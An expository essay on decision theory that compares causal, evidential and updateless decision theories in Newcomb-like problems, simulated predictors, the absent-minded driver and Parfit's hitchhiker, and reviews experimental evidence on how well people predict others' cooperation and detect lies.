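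In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent's choice can depend entirely on whether it uses halving or thirding. Suppose the blackmailer always simulates the agent reading the letter before deciding whether to send it, and the house has a 50% chance of having termites. Somebody reads a letter whether or not there are termites, so an EDT agent that uses halving learns nothing about its house from reading one. It refuses to pay, as a UDT agent does. An agent that uses thirding also counts the readers. If it would pay, the real letter is sent only when the house is sound, so there are two readers in that case and one if there are termites. The chance of termites is then one third. If it would refuse, the numbers are reversed and the chance is two-thirds. The agent therefore pays, because termites are less likely given that it would pay.

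Thirding and halving give the same answer if the number of agents is fixed. A different predictor with 75% accuracy might always run the simulation and then reverse the result a quarter of the time. There are then always two agents, one simulated and one real, and both rules give the agent a probability of one half of being either. Taking one box in the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, so a CDT agent prefers one-boxing by ½ × $500,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500. Summed over the two agents, the advantage is $499,000, as before.

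### Policies that an agent can get stuck in

The same pairings work far beyond Newcomb's problem. Demski's post summarizes a result by Jessica Taylor about memoryless problems, in which an agent may face the same observation more than once without remembering the earlier occasion. The simulated agent's observation and the real agent's can count as two such occasions. Taylor showed that a CDT agent using the self-indication assumption, which generalizes thirding, can follow any policy that UDT recommends. Caspar Oesterheld found a matching result for EDT with the self-sampling assumption, which generalizes halving. Cooper and colleagues attribute a result like Taylor's to a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

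Taylor's result means that the best policy is stable for a CDT agent, in that an agent that expects to follow it on every other occasion has no reason to depart from it on this one. The agent won't necessarily find that policy, since others can be stable too. In a 2022 paper on games of imperfect recall, where players forget what they have done, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a policy is stable for CDT with thirding exactly when no small shift in probability towards any act would raise the policy's expected utility.

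A commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT* shows how badly this can go with a variant of the well-known absent-minded driver problem. The driver comes to two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should always drive on. But if he expects to leave at any exit he reaches, he knows he is at the first. He expects that if he drives on, he will leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1.

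If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is 1 − p + 2p². This falls as p rises from 0 to ¼, and it exceeds its value at p = 0 only when p is more than ½. A CDT driver considers changing only what he does at this exit, so if he starts at p = 0, he stays there. An EDT driver treats what he does at one exit as evidence of what he does at the other, so he compares values of p that apply to both exits and chooses to drive on.

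A more alarming example is the version of MacAskill's bomb in which the simulated agent sees a bomb. Suppose the predictor acts on the wrong forecast 1% of the time and the agent values its death at a loss of $10 million. Taking Right is then by far the better policy, yet a CDT agent that uses thirding and expects to take Left has no reason to change. The simulated agent always sees a bomb, and the real agent sees one only when the predictor errs, so the agent is about 99% sure that it is in the simulation. If it is, taking Right would usually lead the predictor to put a real bomb in Left, which the real agent would then take. An EDT agent that uses halving compares the two policies and takes Right.

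The same reasoning makes UDT's disputed advice to take Left easier to accept at MacAskill's error rate. An agent that sees the bomb and expects to take Left should put the chance that the bomb is real at only about 1 in 10²⁴.

Demski first wrote that CDT with thirding, EDT with halving and Dai's first version of UDT were equivalent. He withdrew the claim after Wei Dai pointed out that they differ in how well they coordinate choices made on different occasions. CDT with thirding can fail to coordinate agents that see the same thing, as with the absent-minded driver. EDT with halving can coordinate those agents, but not agents that see different things. Dai thinks his first version of UDT can probably handle some of those cases, while others seem to need the later version, which chooses whole policies.

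Simulations cause problems if they differ visibly from the real agent. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. A twin that sees its shoes knows which twin it is, so a CDT agent has no reason to cooperate.

### Predictors that run no simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask how far a CDT agent could extend this reasoning to predictors and twins that don't contain simulations. They describe each with a dependence function F. If the agent makes a choice with probability p, F(p) is the probability that the predictor forecasts that choice, or that the twin makes it. For the 75% predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. They then look for beliefs about "being" the predictor or the twin that would make the best policy stable for CDT.

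Some dependence functions behave exactly as if a fixed number of simulations produced them. These are the polynomials that can be written in p and 1 − p without negative coefficients. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and she has to stay silent both times to count as cooperating. Dorothea receives 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one of them defects, Dorothea receives 5 if she is the defector and 0 if she isn't. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora stays silent each time with probability

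F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, thirding assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation. CDT then accepts three policies.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
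| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. CDT allows the middle one only because small changes to it bring no initial improvement.

If F is continuous but isn't a suitable polynomial, enough simulations can approximate it as closely as desired. As the approximation improves, CDT accepts policies that approach the best policies in the original problem. If F is differentiable, no approximation is necessary, because the agent can weight its probability of being the predictor by how strongly the forecast responds to a small change in its policy. The stable policies are again those that no small change would improve, so they include the best one.

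The method fails if F has a jump. Suppose an agent is offered wine that a predictor has poisoned if there was any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking is worth 1 if the wine is safe and −100 if it is poisoned. The best policy is never to drink, which is worth 0. But an agent that expects never to drink knows that the wine is safe, so it would gain by drinking. Supposing that it may be the predictor's simulation doesn't remove this incentive, because a simulation that drinks would only cause the predictor to poison wine that nobody will drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs of this kind make the best policy stable.

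This result requires a predictor that detects even the slightest chance of drinking. If the predictor instead ran ten simulations and poisoned the wine whenever any of them drank, F would be smooth. The best policy would then be to drink about once in 2,000 times, and CDT would accept that policy.

The simulated and real agents must also randomize independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take. If both agents choose at random and independently, the real one finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If they share random numbers, as two copies of a program might, the real agent always picks the empty box and would do better to refuse. A CDT agent pays anyway, because it evaluates its own options while holding the other agent's choice fixed.

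### Whether very accurate prediction requires simulation

Neal argues that to predict people's choices with 99.99% accuracy, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts and the room around them in detail. The predictor can improve its accuracy by sorting people into finer categories, but eventually the details of a person's brain are unlike anything in its data. Some people's choices may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation.

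Neal doubts that this would work for everybody. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it. A rougher copy might be enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being much like the participant, but that with some participants this being would often choose differently. An AI on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal isn't sure whether two identical runs of it would be two conscious beings or one. An agent that uses thirding needs to know how many to count.

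Let R now be the chance that the simulated and real participants choose alike. Neal calculates that one-boxing is worth $999,000 × R more than two-boxing under EDT, and $499,500 more under CDT whatever R is. Both theories therefore recommend one-boxing even if R is one half. An outside observer would then see one-boxers and two-boxers find the million equally often. The simulated participant's choice would still determine whether the real one received the million, but the observer's statistics wouldn't show this effect. Neal doesn't expect such a case to arise, because a simulation that so often chose differently would hardly share the participant's experiences.

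Neal uses these results to defend CDT. Many people find one-boxing most appealing when they imagine a nearly perfect predictor. If a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the agent, CDT also recommends one-boxing in that case, so the appeal of one-boxing there doesn't favour EDT over CDT. The theories disagree about less accurate predictors that sort people into categories, and Neal thinks intuition favours two-boxing in those cases.

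The defence depends on Neal's claim about accuracy. Some people are easy to predict without a simulation, such as a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years. But such a person can usually guess the forecast too, so their choice gives them little new evidence about the box. Neal's claim is more plausible for undecided people, who are the ones the problem was meant for.

### When several simulations make randomizing best

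A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and compare them. Neal considers one that runs three and forecasts whatever most of them do. Suppose every instance, simulated or real, takes one box with probability p, and that they randomize independently. The chance that at least two of the three simulated participants take one box is 3p² − 2p³, so the policy is worth

(3p² − 2p³)M + (1 − p)K.

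At the usual stakes, the best probability p of taking one box is about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. When the real participant takes both boxes, they gain an extra $1,000 and lose nothing. A simulated participant who takes both boxes does no harm unless another simulated participant does too. Neal argues that this refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes the same choice.

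A participant who thinks about the problem from the inside finds the same value of p. There are three simulated participants and one real one, so the chance of being simulated is three-quarters. A simulated participant's choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p)M − ¼K,

and this is zero when p is about 0.99983. However, it is negative when p is 0. A CDT agent that expects every instance to take both boxes sees that a single dissenting simulation couldn't change the majority, so it takes both as well. It ends up with $1,000, stuck like the driver who always leaves at the first exit.

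The calculation comes out differently if the predictor fills the box when any of the three runs takes one box. The policy is then worth

(1 − (1 − p)³)M + (1 − p)K,

which is highest when 3(1 − p)²M = K. At the usual stakes, 1 − p is about 0.018, so the best chance of taking one box is about 0.982. The gain over always taking one box is about $12. A CDT agent can't get stuck at two-boxing in this case, because if the other runs all take both boxes, a single simulated one-boxer is enough to fill the box.

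Randomizing is worth much more when the clear box holds $500,000. Under the any-of-three rule, the best policy is then to take one box with probability about 0.59, which yields about $1,136,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box. With a single simulation, randomizing would be no better than always taking one box.

### Human predictors

The driver who picks up the hitchhiker doesn't simulate him in detail. At most, she briefly imagines him in the city and asks herself whether he would pay. Cooper and colleagues mention research on whether people understand one another by mentally simulating each other, but say it isn't clear how this bears on their argument.

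If the hitchhiker might be a figure in the driver's imagination, a CDT agent would pay as long as the chance of this exceeded 0.001, because paying would get the real hitchhiker rescued, which is worth $999,000 to him after he has paid the $1,000. But even a chance of 0.001 looks too high. The hitchhiker can feel the pavement and remember an address that the driver has never heard of. Her imagined hitchhiker can do neither, even if she imagines him believing that he can. On Neal's functionalist view, only a simulation that reproduced the hitchhiker's thinking in detail would have his experiences.

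Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when no simulation exists. They say that whether an agent should regard something as a copy of itself might depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If a forecast is certain to match the agent's act, perhaps the agent should treat the forecast as itself.

This suggestion would apply to far more than human judgement. Neal's two-category predictor, which is right 77% of the time, has the dependence function F(p) = 0.23 + 0.54p if conditioning on a policy works like conditioning on an act. A CDT agent with suitable beliefs would take one box there too, but it would have to think it might be a forecast derived from library loans or bowling scores. The theorems identify beliefs that would lead a CDT agent to the best policy, but they do not establish whether anyone has reason to hold those beliefs.

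EDT and CDT hitchhikers who don't believe they may be simulations refuse to pay a human driver once they have reached the city. A logical UDT hitchhiker doesn't need to consider whether he is a simulation. He pays if the driver's forecast depends closely enough on how he reasons, even if she runs no conscious simulation of him.

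## How well people and simulated people predict individual choices

People can predict one another's choices better than chance, though usually not by much. Researchers tend to report overall accuracy or an odds ratio instead of the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but you can often calculate that gap from their published figures.

### A Newcomb experiment with an invented predictor

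In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) put a version of Newcomb's problem to 40 people. As Neal describes the experiment, participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The instructions claimed that 92% of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes.

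A program that really had this record would have a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.17, a gap of 0.75. With prizes of 20 and 250 points, EDT favors taking one box whenever the gap exceeds 0.08. An EDT agent that believed the instructions would value taking one box at 230 points and taking both at 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

The program didn't exist. Shafir and Tversky don't report how they filled Box B, but Neal guesses that they put 250 points in it for everyone. If so, the true gap was zero, and each of the 26 one-boxers gave up 20 points and gained nothing in return.

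Neal denies that this was a true Newcomb problem. The 20 points and the 250 were worth about a dollar or less, so participants may have cared about something other than the money, and may not have thought it worth questioning the claim about the program. The whole session took about 40 minutes, so they had little time to think. Their belief in the predictor rested on a lie, and nobody knows whether they thought the advertised accuracy applied to them. Neal also notes that the claimed accuracy differed for one-boxers and two-boxers, but he considers this minor. Ahmed suspects that participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. In that case the tickle defence would apply, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. Neal agrees, but sees little reason to think participants believed this about the program.

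Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, giving a hit rate of 0.70, a false-alarm rate of 0.29 and a gap of 0.41. The rule would have been correct for 28 of the 40 people. Predicting one-boxing for everybody would have been correct for 26, with a gap of zero.

The figure of 0.41 is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured its accuracy. The sample is also so small that, even if they had fixed the rule in advance, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. Neal still finds it plausible that somebody could develop a rule of this kind with a real accuracy well above one half. Such a rule would be a trait-based predictor, with a person's past answers as the trait.

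### Strangers predicting cooperation

In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan found that people who had talked with strangers for half an hour could predict those strangers' choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. The 99 participants talked in groups of three, knowing that they would then play the game with each of the others. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to appear cooperative, like a hitchhiker who doesn't intend to pay.

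Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five later ones, three of which they ran themselves. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a player expects cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that the player expects it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information. Across the six studies the ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

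An odds ratio doesn't determine the gap, but it does limit it. The gap is largest when players are equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, and it can't exceed

(√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1),

where OR is the odds ratio. For a ratio of 2.19 this is 0.19, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.40. Sparks and colleagues found that players expected cooperation too often, so the real gap is probably smaller. If players expected cooperation from 90% of cooperators, for instance, the same odds ratio would imply that they expected it from 80% of defectors.

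Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accuracy in the first of their own studies, where the ratio was 0.90; it was 2.19 in the second and 4.00 in the third. The third study revealed players' decisions afterwards, which makes it more like the hitchhiker's problem, where the driver learns whether she gets her money. But its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 9.5, and even a ratio of 4 allows a gap of at most one third. The pooled figure leaves out players who openly said they would defect, whose partners always believed them. Including them would have raised the estimated accuracy, but their cases are little evidence of whether a driver can detect someone who hides their intentions.

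A gap of 0.19 is far too small to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player in these games. In the 1993 experiment the payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0. Suppose that a partner cooperates exactly when she expects cooperation. Then

cooperating is worth 2h, and

defecting is worth 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f.

Cooperating is better only if the gap exceeds one half. A much less accurate predictor is enough for the hitchhiker, because he stands to gain much more than he pays.

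### When nobody mentions the game

Players who know about a game beforehand can discuss it, make promises and watch for signs of dishonesty. The students in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) could not do this, because the researchers had all 105 of them talk in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then decided, separately for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it to that student, in which case the researchers doubled it. The students gave the money away in 66% of these decisions.

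Four kinds of judges then guessed these decisions, earning a dollar for each correct guess. The students guessed how each of the others had treated them, and how the other two had treated each other. Another 70 people guessed after watching a video of a conversation, and learned about the game only when the video ended. A further 35 knew about the game while they watched. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table follow from the number of correct guesses and the number the researchers expected by chance.

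| Judge | Correct | h | f | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on how others treated them | 53% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Students, on how the other two treated each other | 54% | 0.69 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Viewers who learned of the game afterwards | 56% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Viewers who knew about the game | 52% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Always guessing cooperation would have been right 66% of the time, more often than any of the four groups was. Only the viewers who learned of the game afterwards came close to doing significantly better than chance. Their success came entirely from those judging the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted and found only when they re-examined the data.

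The students seem to have based their guesses on their own behaviour. In 87% of cases, a student guessed that the other person had treated them the same way they had treated that person. The students made their own decisions first, so they may have adjusted their guesses to justify those decisions, or they may have assumed that other people are like themselves. Either way, they resemble the driver who predicts a hitchhiker's choice by asking what she would do in his place.

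Students from wealthier areas cooperated more, and students generally cooperated more with attractive partners, but the judges mostly failed to use such information. When the analysis controlled for students' own choices, students even expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring callousness and manipulation.

Someone who had seen how a student treated one partner would have predicted far more accurately how they treated the other. Of the 88 students for whom Manson and colleagues give a breakdown, 54 cooperated with both partners, 28 defected against both and 6 treated them differently. Using one decision to predict the other gives a hit rate of 108/114 = 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 6/62 = 0.10 and a gap of 0.85. The gap is well above the 0.5 that would make cooperation worthwhile in this game, whose payoffs have the same proportions as in the 1993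 experiment.

A driver can seldom observe anything so informative, because each student made both decisions in one sitting, after one conversation and for identical stakes. Knowing that a hitchhiker had paid for his last lift would give a driver some evidence, but the price, the danger and the hitchhiker's mood might all have been different then. The comparison still suggests that a record of similar choices is much more useful for prediction than a few minutes spent studying a stranger.

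### How well drivers could detect a false promise

The hitchhiker's driver is mainly trying to detect a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges had no training or equipment and didn't know the people they judged. In a typical experiment, each judge assessed 16 statements, each lasting just under a minute. On average, judges classified 54% of statements correctly.

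Separate rates for truths and lies are available for 207 groups of judges. On average, these judges believed 61.3% of the true statements and detected 47.6% of the lies, so they believed 52.5% of the lies. If drivers judge hitchhikers as accurately as these judges did, and each hitchhiker knows whether he will pay, the hit rate is 0.613, the false-alarm rate is 0.525 and the gap is 0.089.

By the earlier condition, a policy of paying is better when the gap times the value of rescue exceeds the hit rate times the price. The rescue must therefore be worth more than

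h / (h − f) = 0.613 / 0.089 ≈ 6.9

times the price. At the usual stakes it is worth a thousand times the price, so paying is clearly the better policy. It yields about $613,000 on average, compared with about $525,000 for refusing. But if a lift worth $5,000 costs $1,000, payers gain about $2,450 on average and refusers about $2,620. With a lift worth $10,000, the payers do better again, by about $280. A UDT hitchhiker who trusts these figures would keep his promise to an ordinary driver when his life is at stake, but might not when he only wants to save himself a long walk.

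The judges' accuracy varied between experiments. When a group's accuracy is the average of its rates for truths and lies, the gap is twice that accuracy minus one. A quarter of the groups averaged about 50% or less, so their gap was roughly zero or negative. The best group averaged 73%, for a gap of 0.46. Small samples account for much of this variation, and Bond and DePaulo estimate that the underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points. If a driver's true accuracy were 58% instead of 54%, and her hit rate were still about 0.61, rescue would have to be worth only about four times the price.

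Groups that detected more lies also tended to believe fewer truths. The researchers conclude that most of the variation came from how suspicious the judges were, not how well they could tell lies from truths. A more suspicious driver doesn't necessarily give hitchhikers more reason to pay. The condition for paying depends only on the ratio of the two trust rates, so if a driver halves both, trusting about 31% of payers and 26% of refusers, the rescue must still be worth about 6.9 times the price.

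An honest hitchhiker may also be unusually hard to recognize. Someone begging for a lift out of the desert has a very strong reason to want to be believed, and Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they have such a reason. They suggest that a truthful person facing high stakes may worry about seeming dishonest and so come to look like the popular image of a liar.

In most of these experiments, half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* and examines the implications of this even split and people's tendency to believe what they hear. If 90% of hitchhikers were honest and drivers judged them as the people in these experiments did, the drivers would be right 60% of the time, but the gap would still be 0.089. Drivers who met few liars might become more trusting, however,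 which would change both rates.

### Reading the choice from the brain

A predictor might do better by measuring brain activity. In 2013, Slezak suggested building a Newcomb predictor that uses scalp electrodes, based on a finding that they can detect some decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of them. Neal calls it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between the prediction and the choice.

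His objection is reasonable, because if the equipment detects a decision that the agent has just made, the agent's deliberation helps cause the prediction. A CDT agent that understood this would have the same reason as an EDT agent to decide on one box. Even a perfect device of this kind would therefore be a poor test of the disagreement between the two theories. It would also be useless to the driver, who has to predict in the desert whether the hitchhiker will pay in the city.

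An earlier scan could help only if something in the brain already settles the later choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that something does, at least in that thinking about Newcomb's problem reveals a view the agent already held. Neal replies that people can reconsider and reach a very different conclusion. He also doubts that examining somebody's brain state would be enough to predict their choices very reliably. The finding about electrodes doesn't resolve this dispute, because a signal that appears less than half a second before awareness doesn't show what was in the brain an hour earlier.

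### Simulated people and averages

A program that imitates a person could serve as a predictor in two ways. It could imitate the driver and judge hitchhikers as she would, or imitate the hitchhiker and show what he would do in the city. Both uses depend on its accuracy about individuals, which can be very different from its accuracy about groups.

Suppose a program imitates the students in the small-talk experiment, and 66% of its simulated students cooperate, the same share as the real ones. If it identifies which students cooperate no better than chance, it will be right about 55% of them and its gap will be zero. The viewers who learned of the game afterwards were right only slightly more often, at 56%, but had a gap of 0.10. A researcher interested in the total amount of money that students hand over would prefer the program, but a student deciding whether to cooperate would learn nothing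 from its forecasts. Among the four groups of human judges, too, the one whose forecasts were closest to the true cooperation rate was the worst at telling cooperators from defectors. These were the students guessing how the other two treated each other, who expected cooperation about 70% of the time.

Comparing a program's accuracy with people's own consistency can also make the program look better at predicting individuals than it is. Suppose people asked the same question twice give the same answer 80% of the time, and a program matches their first answer 68% of the time. The program then matches people's answers 85% as often as they match their own, which is a fair measure of how well it imitates them, but it still gets nearly a third of the answers wrong.

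A simulation of a person could predict their choices wrongly because it is more reasonable than they are. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other player has done, but would defect if they knew, whichever choice the other player had made. A program that noticed that defecting was better in either case would wrongly predict that these people always defect. To predict them correctly, it would have to reproduce the way uncertainty affects their choices.

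### Running the same judge many times

Unlike a human driver, a simulated driver can judge the same hitchhiker repeatedly without remembering earlier verdicts. Suppose each judgment is right 54% of the time, whether or not the hitchhiker is honest, and the errors are independent. The majority of eleven judgments is then right about 61% of the time, which raises the gap between honest and dishonest hitchhikers' chances of being judged honest from 0.08 to about 0.21.

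People tend to believe others. At the average rates from the lie-detection experiments, each judgment has a 61.3% chance of being favourable if the hitchhiker is honest and a 52.5% chance if the hitchhiker is dishonest. Because both figures are above one half, a majority vote with enough judgments results in trusting everybody. The table compares majority voting with a rule that trusts a hitchhiker only if at least 57% of the judgments are favourable.

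| Independent judgments | h, by majority | f, by majority | Gap, by majority | Gap, if 57% must believe him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 | nearly 1 |

With eleven judgments and a majority vote, paying is the better policy if the rescue is worth more than about 3.6 times the price. With 1,001 judgments and the stricter rule, the calculation implies that a judge who is barely better than a coin toss can detect lies almost perfectly. This result should make us doubt that the judgments are independent. Some liars are convincing and some honest people look shifty, and a simulated driver is likely to make the same mistake about such a person every time.

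Suppose instead that the driver has a settled opinion of each hitchhiker, which is right 55% of the time. Any one judgment agrees with her settled opinion 90% of the time and otherwise contradicts it. A single judgment is then right

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54%

of the time, the same as before. A majority of eleven judgments almost always agrees with her settled opinion, so it is right about 55% of the time instead of 61%. More runs would get rid of the last traces of randomness, but they couldn't correct the opinion itself.

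Asking different people avoids some of these shared mistakes, but only helps if their judgments contain useful information. In the small-talk experiment, the six people who guessed each decision agreed no more often than chance. If students are equally likely to expect cooperation from cooperators and defectors, a vote among them can't tell the two apart any better than a single student's guess, however many of them vote.

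If the hitchhiker's choice depends partly on chance, simulating him repeatedly can show how likely he is to pay, but not what he will do on the day. For example, if he would pay 70% of the time, a predictor who knew this exactly could be right about him at most 70% of the time, unless she could also foresee the chance events that decide his choice. And if the simulation of him is inaccurate, repeating it only gives a more precise estimate of what the simulated hitchhiker would do.

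### Whether the prediction would follow a change of policy

All these hit and false-alarm rates compare people who made different choices, or true statements with false ones. They don't show what a predictor would have expected of the same person with a different policy. This matters most to a logical UDT agent, which counts only the part of the gap between the two rates that depends on its decision procedure. If half of the lie-detection gap depended on the hitchhiker's policy and the rest came from other traits, such an agent would pay only if the rescue were worth more than about 14 times the price.

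The lie-detection experiments come closest to showing such a dependence, because the researchers arranged for people to lie or tell the truth. The difference between the two rates is therefore some evidence that lying itself makes people less believable. But a hitchhiker's policy affects his honesty only if he knows it. Someone who sincerely expects to pay, then changes his mind in the city, tells no lie in the desert, so even a driver who could detect every lie would trust him.

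Researchers could test the connection more directly by randomly assigning players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate or defect before they met their partners, without telling the partners. They could then compare how often the partners expected cooperation from each group. If the gap were as large as it is for players who choose freely, the partners would probably be detecting something about the plan itself. If the gap disappeared, partners of players who choose freely would more likely be detecting the kind of person who tends to cooperate. This experiment would still only test policies imposed by someone else, which players might hide more or less easily than policies they had reasoned their way to.

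## When the policy must be settled, and whether a person can keep to it

A hitchhiker can decide to become someone who pays, but if the driver has already predicted whether he will pay, his decision comes too late to change her prediction. Telling an agent to follow the policy that was best beforehand is therefore incomplete without specifying how far back the agent should imagine itself choosing, since different points in time can lead to different advice.

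### Which moment counts as beforehand

An agent that cares only about causal effects should commit itself to taking one box if it can do so before the predictor examines it, because the predictor will then find a one-boxer. After the examination, the commitment's only effect is to lose the agent $1,000. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who examines the agent as early as possible, by reading its DNA at birth. At every point in the agent's life after that, CDT recommends a policy of taking both boxes. This is one reason they use conditional probability to judge which policy is best.

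A late commitment can still be evidence about the forecast. Suppose that the DNA predictor is right 75% of the time and that committing to one box at age forty is as good a sign of the relevant DNA as taking one box. Committing to one box is then worth $499,000 more than committing to both if calculated with conditional probabilities, but $1,000 less by the causal calculation. If a coin toss decided which commitment each person made, the commitment would not be evidence about the forecast, and both calculations would favour committing to both boxes.

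For logical UDT, the date of the prediction doesn't matter in itself. If the predictor treats a stretch of DNA as a marker, she is reading a trait, and the agent takes both boxes. But the agent would take only one if she could work out from the DNA how it would reason about the boxes.

| When the agent commits | Causal commitment | Policy-level EDT | Logical UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines its reasoning | One box | One box | One box |
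| After she has examined its reasoning | Both | One box | One box |
| At any age, after she has read a DNA marker | Both | One box | Both |

The column for policy-level EDT assumes that the agent's prior doesn't already include its DNA or the forecast.

Only someone other than the agent, such as a parent choosing between embryos, could causally influence what the DNA reading finds. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that a prediction made before the agent's birth tests an "agent generator", and that this is a separate question from how rationally the resulting agents decide.

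Greene compares three philosophers' views on which earlier time an agent should evaluate its plans from. In 1986 David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximized expected utility at some earlier time, but he didn't say which time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990) uses the time when it made a resolution. This approach fails in the usual Newcomb problem, where the agent first hears of the prediction when it is offered the boxes and has had no chance to make a resolution. In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), the agent does what it would have bound itself to do given its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence, whether or not it ever made a resolution.

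Greene finds a problem with the causal version of Meacham's theory. An agent stripped of all its evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has been made yet. If s is the probability that it hasn't, binding itself to taking one box is better only when s(h − f)M > K. This requires s to exceed about 0.001 with a nearly perfect predictor, and 0.002 with one that is right 75% of the time. Nobody knows how to assign such a probability without evidence. Greene suggests that FDT may avoid the problem, since it considers the output of a decision function and not the agent's position in time.

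### What an EDT agent would pay to be bound

An EDT agent can see the advantage of a policy in advance and still expect to abandon it. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that a predictor with an accuracy of 0.75 has yet to make her forecast. The agent knows that it will take both boxes if it sees them full, so it expects

0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000.

If something bound it to leave the $1,000 whenever both boxes were full, it would expect

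0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $1,000 = $750,250.

The agent would therefore pay up to $499,250 to be bound. A blindfold would be nearly as good. If the predictor forecasts what the blindfolded agent will do, the agent takes one box and expects $750,000, so it would pay up to $499,000 for the blindfold. The blindfold is worth $250 less because a blindfolded agent can't collect the $1,000 when the second box is empty.

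In general, the agent would pay (2R − 1)M − RK to be bound and (2R − 1)M − K to be kept from looking.

| Accuracy R | Price of being bound | Price of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $19,490 | $19,000 |
| 0.75 | $499,250 | $499,000 |
| 0.99 | $979,010 | $979,000 |

A CDT agent would pay the same price to be bound if the predictor had not yet examined it, but would pay nothing afterwards. The EDT agent would still pay after the forecast, provided that it hadn't seen inside the boxes and that buying the commitment was good evidence of a favourable forecast. Once it had seen that both boxes were full, the EDT agent would pay up to $1,000 to be released from the commitment.

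A UDT agent has no use for the binding, since it would leave the $1,000 anyway. But if the predictor is imperfect, the agent may pay a great deal to prove what it would do. Suppose a hitchhiker reliably pays, and the driver believes truths and lies at the ordinary rates, 61.3% and 52.5%. The hitchhiker's policy is worth about $612,000. If he could post a bond that the driver was sure to trust, he would expect $999,000, so the bond is worth about $387,000 to him. For a hitchhiker who would otherwise refuse to pay, it is worth $474,000. About $387,000 of that comes from the driver being sure he will pay, and only about $87,000 from the change in what he would do.

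### Paying for better news

In 1981 David Lewis charged that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, like the proverbial ostrich. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because FDT also recommends taking one box and doesn't recommend managing the news. They consider a version of the problem in which experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. They say an EDT agent would pay, and that this may be a problem, but not a serious one, because paying prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake.

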